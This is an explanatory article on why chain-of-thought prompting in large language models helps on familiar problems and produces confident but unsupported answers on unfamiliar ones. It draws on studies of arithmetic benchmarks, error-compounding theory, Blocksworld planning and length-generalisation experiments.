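# Why chain-of-thought prompting fails on unfamiliar questions and produces improvised answers

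## What chain-of-thought prompting does

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue, and the prompt is the text that a user gives it to continue. A user can ask for the steps in two ways. In few-shot prompting, the prompt gives a few solved problems with their steps written out, followed by the user's question. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains the question and an instruction such as "think step by step", without any examples.

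The technique spread in 2022 because it raised accuracy on arithmetic word problems by a wide margin. The way a model generates text produces both this benefit and a weakness. When a question requires something that neither the prompt nor the training prepared the model for, the model often continues to generate plausible steps and gives a wrong answer in the same confident wording as a right one.

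### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product:

p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

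The model predicts each token from all the tokens before it. Once it has written "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 is part of the input, and later tokens can depend on it just as if the user had typed it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes the result as splitting the problem into steps so small that none requires reasoning.

Writing out steps also gives the model more computation. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, so a model that must answer at once has very few passes to find the answer. If it writes sixty tokens first, it gets sixty more passes. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes this as computation that extends beyond the model's layers.

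Extra computation alone does not seem to be enough. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that named the method, tested this on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In one test, the examples in the prompt had rows of dots in place of the steps, so that the model produced extra tokens with no reasoning in them. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, LaMDA solved 6.4% of problems with dots, 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote real steps. When the steps came after the answer, too late to influence it, LaMDA solved 6.1%. This suggests that both the content of the steps and their position matter. The result with dots is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, since LaMDA had presumably not been trained to use blank tokens.

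### One problem, three prompts

Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with a word problem about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

In the direct version, the prompt contains one other question and its answer, with no working. That question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer is 11. After this prompt, the model incorrectly answered 27 to the apple question.

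The second version keeps the question about Roger and adds the steps of the solution: Roger starts with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. With this version, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

The third version omits the Roger example, so the prompt contains only the question and "Let's think step by step". An invented example of the output is "There are 23 apples at the start. Lunch takes 20 and leaves 3, and 6 more make 9." *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this version. Its method runs the model twice, first to obtain the steps and then to obtain the answer. The second prompt contains the question, the model's own steps and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

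The worked example, Roger's problem, uses multiplication and addition but not the subtraction that the cafeteria problem needs. The example showed the model how to lay out an answer by stating the starting quantity, working through the changes, and finishing with "The answer is". The model learned subtraction in training. A chain of thought can therefore go wrong because of either the example or the training.

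### The results of 2022

Eight worked examples raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 (an OpenAI model) with further training on such problems and a second model to check its answers. Kojima and colleagues tested a later version of GPT-3 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

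| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The third row surprised people at the time because adding the same sentence to every task produced most of the improvement that the hand-written examples did. Accuracy depended on the exact wording. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5% on MultiArith, and "Abrakadabra!" reached 15.5%, below the score with no added sentence.

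The effect also depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 4.9% to 4.1% when it wrote out steps, and Wei and colleagues observed that small models produced chains that were fluent but illogical.

### What stays fixed

In few-shot prompting, someone chooses the worked examples before the question arrives. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used them for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. They used a separate set of four for the fifth, which was multiple choice. Later variants retrieve examples that resemble the question, but these are still in the prompt before the model starts writing. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only an instruction, so the form of the steps depends on what the model learned in training.

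A person who has just read Roger's solution and now faces a new problem first decides whether his method applies. If it does not, she may alter it, try a smaller case, look something up or give up. Chain-of-thought prompting has no separate step for any of this. The model can write "this method does not apply here", but only if those words are a probable continuation of the text so far. A prompt with eight confidently worded solutions makes a ninth in the same form very probable, whether or not that form suits the question.

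The form of the examples often suits the question well enough. Wei and colleagues also tried examples by different writers, including crowd workers with no background in machine learning, and all of them beat direct answering on arithmetic by a large margin. Problems arise when the form requires a step that the model cannot supply. In one of their questions, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM wrote that she got 4 × 6 = 24 pieces. The right answer is 8, because 4 feet are 48 inches and 48 / 6 = 8.

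The multiplication is an unsupported step, meaning an intermediate statement that doesn't follow from the question, the earlier steps, or any fact the model reliably gets right. The 24 is an improvised answer, meaning a final answer that rests on unsupported steps or on the nearest familiar pattern. The term doesn't imply any intention on the model's part. An improvised answer can also be right. In another problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go to eat. LaMDA calculated 12 for each group, then correctly gave 12 as the number remaining without subtracting anything.

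### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

The training distribution is the range of problems and solutions a model was trained on and how often each kind appeared. An out-of-distribution question differs from those problems in task, length, wording or the combination of steps it needs. Coverage is how well the training data represent both the individual steps a question needs and their combination. Coverage can be good for each step but poor for the combination. For example, the training data may include thousands of percentage problems and thousands of currency conversions, but hardly any problems that need both.

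A restaurant bill can illustrate the three kinds of shift that experimenters use most. Suppose a model has learned only to total bills of three to five dishes, written as lists.

- **Task:** the question is now which of two diners owes the other money, after one of them has paid for both.
- **Length:** the bill has forty dishes.
- **Format:** the dishes and prices are the same as before, but they arrive in a rambling text message.

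A person would find the second tedious and hardly notice the third. Each one departs from what a model learned, and experiments are needed to measure how much each hurts the model's performance.

The discussion so far concerns questions that differ from the training data. Questions can also differ from the examples in the prompt, and researchers sometimes use the same words for both. Wei and colleagues, for example, call a test "out-of-domain" when it needs more steps than the examples in the prompt, whether or not the model saw similar questions in training.

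An experiment by Kojima and colleagues separates the effect of unsuitable examples from that of poor coverage in training. GPT-3 solved 27.0% of the MultiArith problems when the prompt contained worked examples about everyday common sense, 88.2% with matching arithmetic examples, and 78.7% with no examples, only the instruction to think step by step. The model could evidently do the arithmetic, so the 27.0% was due to the unsuitable examples, not poor coverage in training.

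The opposite case, in which the examples fit the question but the training does not, is harder to demonstrate in a commercial model because outsiders rarely know what the training data contain. Kojima and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

### Which tasks gain from written steps

Chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, although its early successes encouraged a belief that it helps with any question that takes thought. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (those that a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

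Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the output. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, reports a similar pattern in newer work, where direct answers were about as good as chain-of-thought answers in several settings.

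Sprague and colleagues also tested where the gain comes from. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and compared ways of carrying it out. On many datasets, models that answered immediately after writing the plan got only part of the benefit. Working through the plan in writing did better, and having an ordinary program execute it did better still in most settings. Written steps seem to help mainly with carrying out a procedure and keeping track of its results. A large gain on arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that a model can find a procedure for a question unlike those it has learned.

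### Prompting newer models

Many newer models write out steps without being asked, and reasoning models are trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of them. This changes what the prompt contributes. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models such as the Qwen2.5 series on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder benchmark. For the stronger models, worked examples gave no better accuracy than an instruction to reason step by step. The examples mainly affected the format of the answer. They had looked useful because common scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer, which marked many correct answers written without examples as wrong. In most settings, replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" barely changed accuracy. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained from examples.

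Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that examples can do harm. They tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, again with percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Best score with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B (specialised in mathematics) | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
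| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The two studies partly conflict. If strong models ignored the examples, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, Mathstral would not have lost almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to the effort of adapting to someone else's style and format. One of their comparisons supports this explanation. When the examples were Mathstral's own earlier solutions, it scored up to 83.6%, about the same as with no examples. The questions came from the same benchmark in both cases, so the style and format of the human-written examples seem to have caused the loss.

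Neither study included the leading models of 2026, and both used well-known benchmarks of school and competition mathematics, which developers train such models heavily to solve. The results show that newer models depend less on the prompt for the form of their steps, but not how the same models perform on questions that the training data cover poorly.

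## How learned steps can answer a question never seen in training

A model can answer a question unlike any in its training data if it has learned each step of the answer separately and writes the steps out in order. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of the climate of France's capital. Encyclopedia articles about countries name the capital but rarely describe its climate, which appears instead in articles about cities. A model trained on such articles has seldom seen France and an oceanic climate together. Once it has written that the capital of France is Paris, however, it only has to give the climate of Paris, which the training data cover well.

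Their explanation is that training data are local, meaning that a document usually covers a few closely related things. Documents overlap, and a chain of thought can use the overlaps to connect things that no single document connects. It can't connect things when the training data contain no link between them.

### Linking facts that never appear together

Suppose that some documents mention rain and train delays, others mention train delays and late meetings, and none mention rain and late meetings together. The invented figures are:

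- It rains on 25% of days.
- Trains run late on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days.
- Meetings start late on 70% of days when trains run late and 10% of days when they don't.

To find how often meetings start late on rainy days, a model can go through the trains. If A is rain, B is late trains and C is a late meeting, then

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58

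A model that skips the step about trains has no data on rain and meetings together. The closest thing it has learned is how often meetings start late overall, which is on 31% of days in this example. If it answers 31%, it gives the same answer whatever the weather. The 58% calculated through the trains is right only if rain affects meetings through the trains alone. If rain also delays people who drive, 58% is too low.

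Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on small language models that they trained from scratch on artificial data. The data came from networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. Each training sample listed the values of some of the variables. In each network, the researchers kept 25 strongly related pairs apart, so that no sample contained both members of a pair, and later asked the model for the probability of one member given the other. They compared three kinds of training data:

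- **Local:** each sample contained variables that were close together in the network.
- **Wrongly local:** the samples contained clusters of variables, but the clusters came from a different network, so their members mostly had little influence on one another.
- **Fully observed:** each sample contained nearly all the variables, apart from one member of each separated pair.

With local data, the models estimated the separated pairs significantly better when they wrote out intermediate variables than when they answered directly. They did about as well with intermediate variables they generated themselves as with the ideal ones chosen by the researchers. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. With fully observed data, writing out steps made little difference. With wrongly local data, the models never reliably learned the individual links, so they had no dependable steps to chain together.

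The models trained on wrongly local data gave answers close to the overall frequency of the target variable, like the 31% in the example above. The mean squared difference between their direct answers and that frequency was between 0.02 and 0.03, compared with about 0.12 for models trained on local data. Answering with the overall frequency is a simple form of improvisation, since the answer is plausible on average but barely uses the information in the question.

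The benefit of written steps also depended on averaging ten chains for each estimate. With only one or two chains, the estimates were worse than direct answers. A single chain can include only one value for each intermediate variable, so in the rain example the trains are either late, which leads to 70%, or on time, which leads to 10%. The capital of France has only one correct value, so that question doesn't have this problem.

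The researchers also proved a version of the result for variables arranged in a line, where training shows only neighbouring pairs. In their proof, the ideal model estimates each link as a mixture of the true probability and a uniform guess. For a pair that never appears together in training, the direct answer is a uniform guess. The answer through the intermediate variables gives some weight to the true probability, so it is always less biased, but that weight shrinks with every link. If the weight is 90% for each link, it falls to 81% over two links and about 35% over ten.

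### A limit on the error of the whole chain

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a more general result for a model that has practised individual steps but never seen the complete task. They measure error by risk, which is the average of a loss that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct tokens. In slightly simplified notation, their first theorem is

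R(F) ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

- T is the number of steps, counting the final answer as a step.
- k is the number of tokens in each step.
- F is the whole process of applying the same model T times, each time to the text so far.
- R(F) is the risk of the final answer on the new task.
- Rᵢ is the risk at step i when all the earlier steps are correct.
- B is the largest loss that the measure allows, and log is the natural logarithm.

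The theorem assumes that the model always writes its most probable token, that every question has a correct chain, and that the text before each step contains everything the step needs.

The proof follows the chain up to its first mistake. Until then, the model's text matches the correct chain, so the chance that the first mistake occurs at step i is no greater than the chance that the model errs at step i when given the correct chain up to that point. When the model writes a wrong token, it gave the right token a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2 on that token, or (log 2)/k averaged over the step. A small risk at a step therefore guarantees a small chance of a mistake there. Adding up these chances over all the steps gives the theorem.

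The theorem's form is more useful than its numbers. Since the loss can't exceed B, the bound is informative only when the step risks add up to less than (log 2)/k. For 20 steps of 10 tokens, this requires an average risk of about 0.0035 per step, or roughly 99.7% probability on each correct token. The additive form is harder to improve on. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which every mistake carries through to the answer, and the final risk grows in proportion to the sum of the step risks.

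A further result covers steps that differ between training and the new task. For each step, it adds to the bound the largest difference in risk between the training version and the version the task needs, across all the models that training could have produced. If training never included one of the steps, the data place no useful limit on that difference. A single such term can push the bound above B, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the answer, however well the model has learned the other steps. The model might still get the step right, for instance because the step resembles one it has learned.

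### When a correct step follows a wrong one

Even a model that carries out its last step perfectly can give a wrong answer if an earlier step was wrong. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, separate these two sources of error. They use the example of 7 × 26 for a model that has learned only to multiply single digits, multiply by ten and add. A fixed rule divides the problem into four questions:

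1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 10 × 14 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

The chain helps by turning an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, ending with an addition. Zhang and colleagues measure the remaining difficulty by the oracle-trajectory risk, which is the model's average error on the last question when all the earlier answers are correct. The chain also introduces a trajectory-mismatch risk, which comes from reaching the wrong last question. If the model writes 7 × 2 = 16, the last question becomes 160 + 42. The model adds these correctly and gets 202, which is 20 too high. The total risk is at most the sum of these two risks.

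How much an early error matters depends on how strongly each step responds to changes in the previous ones. Let φ be the most that a change in a question can change the model's answer, relative to the size of the change, and let δ be the corresponding figure for how earlier questions and answers affect the next question. In most cases, the worst-case mismatch after K steps is proportional to

1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)ᴷ⁻²

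For 20 steps, this sum is about 2 if φδ is 0.5, exactly 19 if it is 1, and about 4,400 if it is 1.5. However, if φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, errors can grow exponentially even when φδ is below 1.

Some steps have no limit on their sensitivity. If a chain applies one tax rate to totals above 100 and another to all other totals, getting 100.1 instead of 99.9 changes the rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that in such cases the mismatch can be as large as the loss allows, even when the model's answer to every individual question is almost exact.

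The analysis assumes that the rule for dividing up the question is available when the model needs it. In the multiplication example, the rule supplies the four questions and the model only has to answer them. With an unfamiliar problem, the model often has to find such a rule first, so a favourable result from this theory may overstate how well the model would do.

### How quickly errors add up

In the simplest estimate, steps fail independently and any error makes the final answer wrong. If each step is correct with probability p, a chain of n steps is correct with probability pⁿ.

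| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Both assumptions can fail. Errors often occur together, for example when a model misreads the question and gets every later step wrong. If the same 2% of questions caused all the errors, 98% of 20-step chains would be correct, not 67%. If no chain had more than one error, 40% of chains would contain one. The same accuracy per step can therefore leave anywhere from 60% to 98% of chains free of errors.

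A chain that contains an error can also end in the correct answer. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined multiplications of four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size the model had not seen in training. Of the correct final answers, 82.3% followed a chain with at least one error. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised many products, so it could give the right answer without relying on its own steps.

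A chain can also recover. Let ε be the chance that a correct chain goes wrong at the next step, and c the chance that a wrong chain returns to a correct state. If sₙ is the chance that the chain is in a correct state after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

Over many steps, sₙ approaches c / (c + ε). With an error rate of 5% and no recovery, 36% of chains are correct after 20 steps. With a 5% chance of recovery at each step, 56% are correct after 20 steps, and the share levels off at 50% as chains get longer. Dziri and colleagues use a similar formula to argue that long chains will nearly always fail. Their argument assumes that recovery happens only by luck and is much rarer than error, which doesn't fit a model that checks its work. If a model with the same 5% error rate had a 50% chance of repairing an error at each later step, about 91% of its chains would be correct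 however long they were.

To recover, the model must recognise that something is wrong and know the right step. A model that slips in a familiar multiplication may do both on a second attempt. If it never learned the step, a second attempt draws on the same poor coverage as the first, so c is likely to be much lower.

### Steps or fragments of solutions

In these theories, a model can reuse a learned step wherever it is needed. Dziri and colleagues argue instead that models often match parts of a new solution to parts of solutions they saw in training, without learning the general procedure.

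To test this, they represented each solution as a graph that shows which intermediate results depend on which others. For a multiplication, the graph contains the one-digit products, the carries and the sums. For each intermediate result a model produced, they checked whether the training data contained the same complete calculation leading up to it. On multiplication and on a puzzle about choosing numbers from a list, such calculations appeared in the training data significantly more often when the model's final answer was right than when it was wrong.

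They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions up to a fixed size. It was almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy fell sharply on other sizes. After further training on solutions with every step written out, it was again near-perfect on familiar sizes but failed completely on problems that needed longer or wider calculations. When they analysed individual steps from GPT-3 and GPT-4, they usually found more correct operations on wrong earlier results than mistakes in the operation itself.

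Fragments can make a wrong answer look nearly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends heavily on their first digits. Dziri and colleagues found that models learned both patterns. Such a model can produce a number of the right size, with the correct first and last digits, without carrying out the multiplication.

The evidence that models match fragments is a correlation, and the researchers could not examine the models' internal computation. Fragments that are common in training may also be easier for other reasons. The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence, because the training solutions contained every operation those problems needed. But that result comes from one older model and one way of writing out the steps, and later experiments have had more success.

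### Training on written steps

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, trained models on several tasks that combine smaller ones. Models trained on questions and answers alone were almost perfect on familiar combinations but did very badly on new ones, even after more than 10 million examples. Models trained on chains of thought could match the answer-only models with up to 80% less data. Chains with smaller steps also led to better results on new combinations.

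An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (2025), includes a simple mathematical model of training on chains that leave steps out. In that model, performance on new combinations decays exponentially with the number of missing steps. This fits the locality account, since each omission leaves a gap that the trained model has to cross in one step.

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, also found that models trained on chains of thought could combine skills in new ways, whereas models trained without them failed on unseen combinations. The improvement persisted when the training data contained some noise. The researchers identified a two-stage circuit in the models trained on chains, with one stage for each step. These models computed the intermediate result in earlier layers than models trained without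 chains, which left more layers for the second step. As Liang and colleagues point out, the theoretical analysis covers only two-step tasks, so it can't show how well the ability extends to long chains.

Liang and colleagues tested longer chains with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a task they call Atom-Task. Each question gives a string of symbols and a list of operations to apply in order, such as reversing the string or removing duplicates. One training set contained 5,000 single-step examples and another contained about 1,660 three-step examples, so the total number of steps was roughly the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new questions.

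| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, with written steps | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step, with written steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Single-step, answers only | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three-step, answers only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

The model trained on three-step chains still answered 79.3% of nine-step questions correctly, whereas GPT-3 failed completely on larger multiplications. The models and tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to one cause, but the format of the chain probably contributed. Each step in Atom-Task recorded the current string and the remaining operations, so the model had everything it needed in its most recent text. When Liang and colleagues removed this record in a version of the test that used mixed chain lengths for training, average accuracy on seven-step questions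 fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

The model trained on single steps did much worse on nine-step questions than it would have if its errors were independent. Its 91.8% accuracy over three steps corresponds to about 97% per step. At that rate, it would solve 77% of nine-step questions, but it solved 22.3%, so the individual steps must have become less reliable in longer chains. This is probably because a nine-step question begins with a longer list of operations than the model had seen, so even a familiar operation appears in an unfamiliar context. In the terms of the bound, the training version of the step then differs from the version the task needs.

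Liang and colleagues also left one operation at a time out of all the multi-step training examples. With written steps, accuracy on nine-step questions ranged from 66.7% when they left out duplication to 87.1% when they left out reversal. With answers only, accuracy was 5.5% when they left out reversal. But the single-step examples still included the missing operation, so the model only had to use a step it had already learned in a new combination.

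## When the worked examples in the prompt do not fit the question

Training changes a model's parameters, whereas worked examples in a prompt change only the text that the model continues. If a model could learn a general method from a few such examples, it could apply the method to questions that are longer or start from a different situation. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with puzzles about stacking blocks. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew beyond the size of the examples, and the paper concludes that the models were matching patterns and had not learned the procedure. The fall in accuracy is clear for the models tested, but some of the paper's own results don't fit that conclusion.

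### Stacking blocks

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in automated planning. Lettered blocks sit on a table or on top of one another, and a hand moves them one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, lift a block off another, put a block down on the table or place it on another block. It can't move a block that has something on top of it. Each question gives a starting arrangement and a goal, and the answer is a list of moves. An answer is correct only if every move is legal when it is made and the last one completes the goal. A program can check this.

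Researchers can generate new Blocksworld problems of any size, whereas GSM8K has a fixed set of questions, and a particular new problem is unlikely to be in the training data. The problems are also easy for ordinary planning software, which solved every one in the study.

Much of the study uses a very simple version, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given in the goal. A tower of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) moves. The examples for this version show towers of two and three blocks, which take two and four moves, while the test problems have 3 to 20 blocks and take up to 38 moves.

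### From general to specific prompts

Stechly and colleagues compared five chain-of-thought prompts, which range from a bare instruction to examples of one narrow kind of problem.

| Prompt | What it gives the model | Problems it should work for |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | The instruction to think step by step | Any question |
| Progression proof | An explanation of what makes a plan correct, and examples that justify each move | Any planning problem in the same formal language |
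| Universal algorithm | Examples that take every tower apart and then build the goal from the bottom | Any Blocksworld problem |
| Stacking | Examples that build one tower from blocks on the table | Single-tower problems |
| Alphabetical stacking | Examples that build a tower in alphabetical order | Single-tower problems with alphabetical goals |

The universal-algorithm prompt demonstrates a method that solves any Blocksworld problem, with a plan at most twice as long as the shortest possible one. A person who understood the examples could apply it to any such problem. But when the researchers tested each prompt on the problems it should work for, written steps brought no meaningful improvement except on the narrowest sets of problems. One such set has alphabetical goals, where the model only has to keep adding the next letter until no blocks are left.

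The researchers then gave the same 261 single-tower problems to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The table shows the percentage of correct plans for every prompt they compared on these problems.

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Step by step | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| General Blocksworld examples, plans only | 13.7 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
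| Progression proof | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Universal algorithm | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Single-tower examples, plans only | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Stacking | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 59.3% with the stacking prompt and reached 51.3% with the universal-algorithm prompt. Claude 3 Opus did considerably better with the universal-algorithm prompt than with the stacking prompt. These results, from Stechly and colleagues' own table, contradict their claim that only the stacking prompt, the most specific one, retains anything close to the improvement.

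The paper gives no error bars. With 261 problems, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4 points if the samples are independent. The stacking prompt's leads of 8 points for GPT-4 and 3.5 points for GPT-4-Turbo could therefore be due to chance, though the universal-algorithm prompt's lead of 12.6 points for Claude 3 Opus probably isn't.

The table does support a different conclusion, that the examples have to show how to choose the next move. The stacking and universal-algorithm prompts both do this by identifying the block that belongs at the bottom, then the block that goes on top of it, and so on. The progression proof explains only why each move is legal. For instance, it says block D can be picked up because D is on the table with nothing on it and the hand is empty, but that would also justify picking up any other free block. Examples that contained only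 finished plans didn't help much either, even when they showed the right kind of problem.

The universal-algorithm result also involves some transfer. Its examples begin by taking towers apart, but the test problems had no towers, so the model had to skip that step and continue with the rest of the method.

Accuracy fell as the towers grew, whichever prompt the researchers used. Even so, GPT-4 must have solved many problems larger than its examples. Only about 15 of the 261 problems matched a height in the stacking examples, assuming the problems were spread evenly over heights from 3 to 20. GPT-4 solved about 155, many more than a model could solve by only copying the examples, but far fewer than it would solve if it had learned the procedure and could carry it out reliably, since the procedure is the same for 20 blocks as for 3.

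Self-consistency, which has the model write several chains for the same question and takes the most common answer, didn't fix the problem. With five chains per problem, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy with the stacking prompt fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, and Claude 3 Opus's rose slightly, from 24.5% to 26.4%. For most problems, the five chains gave five different plans, so the choice among them was random.

None of the three models is a reasoning model, so these percentages show how well prompting worked on the leading models of 2023 and early 2024.

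### Longer versions of familiar tasks

Stechly and colleagues also made longer versions of three tasks like those in earlier chain-of-thought research and tested GPT-4-Turbo on them.

- **Coin flips:** a coin starts heads up, each of up to 28 people either flips it or leaves it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up.
- **Last letters:** the model joins the last letters of up to 20 words, so "Craig Alice" gives "ge".
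- **Arithmetic:** the model simplifies an expression with up to 29 operations, such as 3 / (9 − (5 + (1))), which equals 1.

The prompts contained at most three worked examples, all of them short. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all lengths.

| Prompt | Coin flips | Last letters | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 56.4 | 10.0 | 24.1 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7 | 52.5 | 56.1 |
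| Worked examples | 98.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 |

On coin flips, the method carried over to problems far longer than the examples. This task only requires the model to count the flips and decide whether the number is odd or even. In an extended test with up to 75 people, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people, and its accuracy first dropped below 90% at 31 people. On last letters and arithmetic, written steps helped with short problems, but the benefit shrank quickly as the problems got longer.

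Wrong answers to long last-letter problems contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. By Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, they were closer to the correct answer than the wrong answers from direct prompting. Stechly and colleagues take this as evidence that the examples change the style of the output without teaching the procedure. The model may instead be following the procedure but losing its place, which would also give the right letters in the wrong order.

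In one response in the paper, a model keeps adding steps after it has used every word in the question. The task was to take one letter from each word, with the letter's position matching the word's, so a third word would supply its third letter. The examples had one and two words, and the question was "Analy Daniel", for which the answer is "aa". The model found both letters correctly, but then went back to "Analy" for a third letter, to "Daniel" for a fourth, and so on up to a sixth, which it got wrong. It answered "aaaiye". Nothing in the two-word question supports the four extra steps, but each has exactly the same form as the steps in the examples.

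With worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo averaged 26.0% on this task and 27.0% on a version that asked for the last vowel of each word. Both scores are about half its score on last letters. The two rules are less familiar, but they are also harder to apply, so the lower scores can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

### Prompts that work on longer problems

Wei and colleagues found some evidence that examples can carry over to longer problems. They gave models last-letter examples with two-word names and tested them on longer names. The largest version of PaLM solved nearly all the two-word names, 94.8% of the three-word names and 63.0% of the four-word names. The 62-billion-parameter version solved 59.6% of the three-word names and 13.4% of the four-word names. Larger models also solved longer coin-flip problems than the examples showed, though less accurately than short ones. Although Stechly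 and colleagues reached an opposing conclusion, in both studies the method carried over to somewhat longer problems and became less reliable as the length grew.

How the examples lay out the steps also affects accuracy. When three people wrote coin-flip examples for LaMDA, its accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6%. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly. A failure with one set of examples is therefore weak evidence that no examples would work.

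In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) changed the prompt layout so that a longer problem repeats a step from the examples. The model first divides the question into smaller questions, following examples of how to do so, and then answers them in order, with all its earlier answers in the prompt. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", it answers for "think", then "think, machine", then the full list. The answer for "think, machine" is "ke", so the model only has to add the "g" from "learning" to get "keg".

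The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt used the same two lists as examples, but it found all the letters first and joined them at the end. With that layout, a 12-word list requires the model to join 12 letters at once, when the examples joined only two or three. In least-to-most prompting, the model adds one letter at a time however long the list is. The researchers tested a GPT-3 model on 500 lists of each length, with these percentages of correct answers:

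| Length of list | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 0.0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 words | 0.0 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 words | 0.0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 words | 0.0 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 words | 0.0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

More examples didn't close the gap. With eight examples in place of two, chain-of-thought prompting reached 38.4% on 12-word lists.

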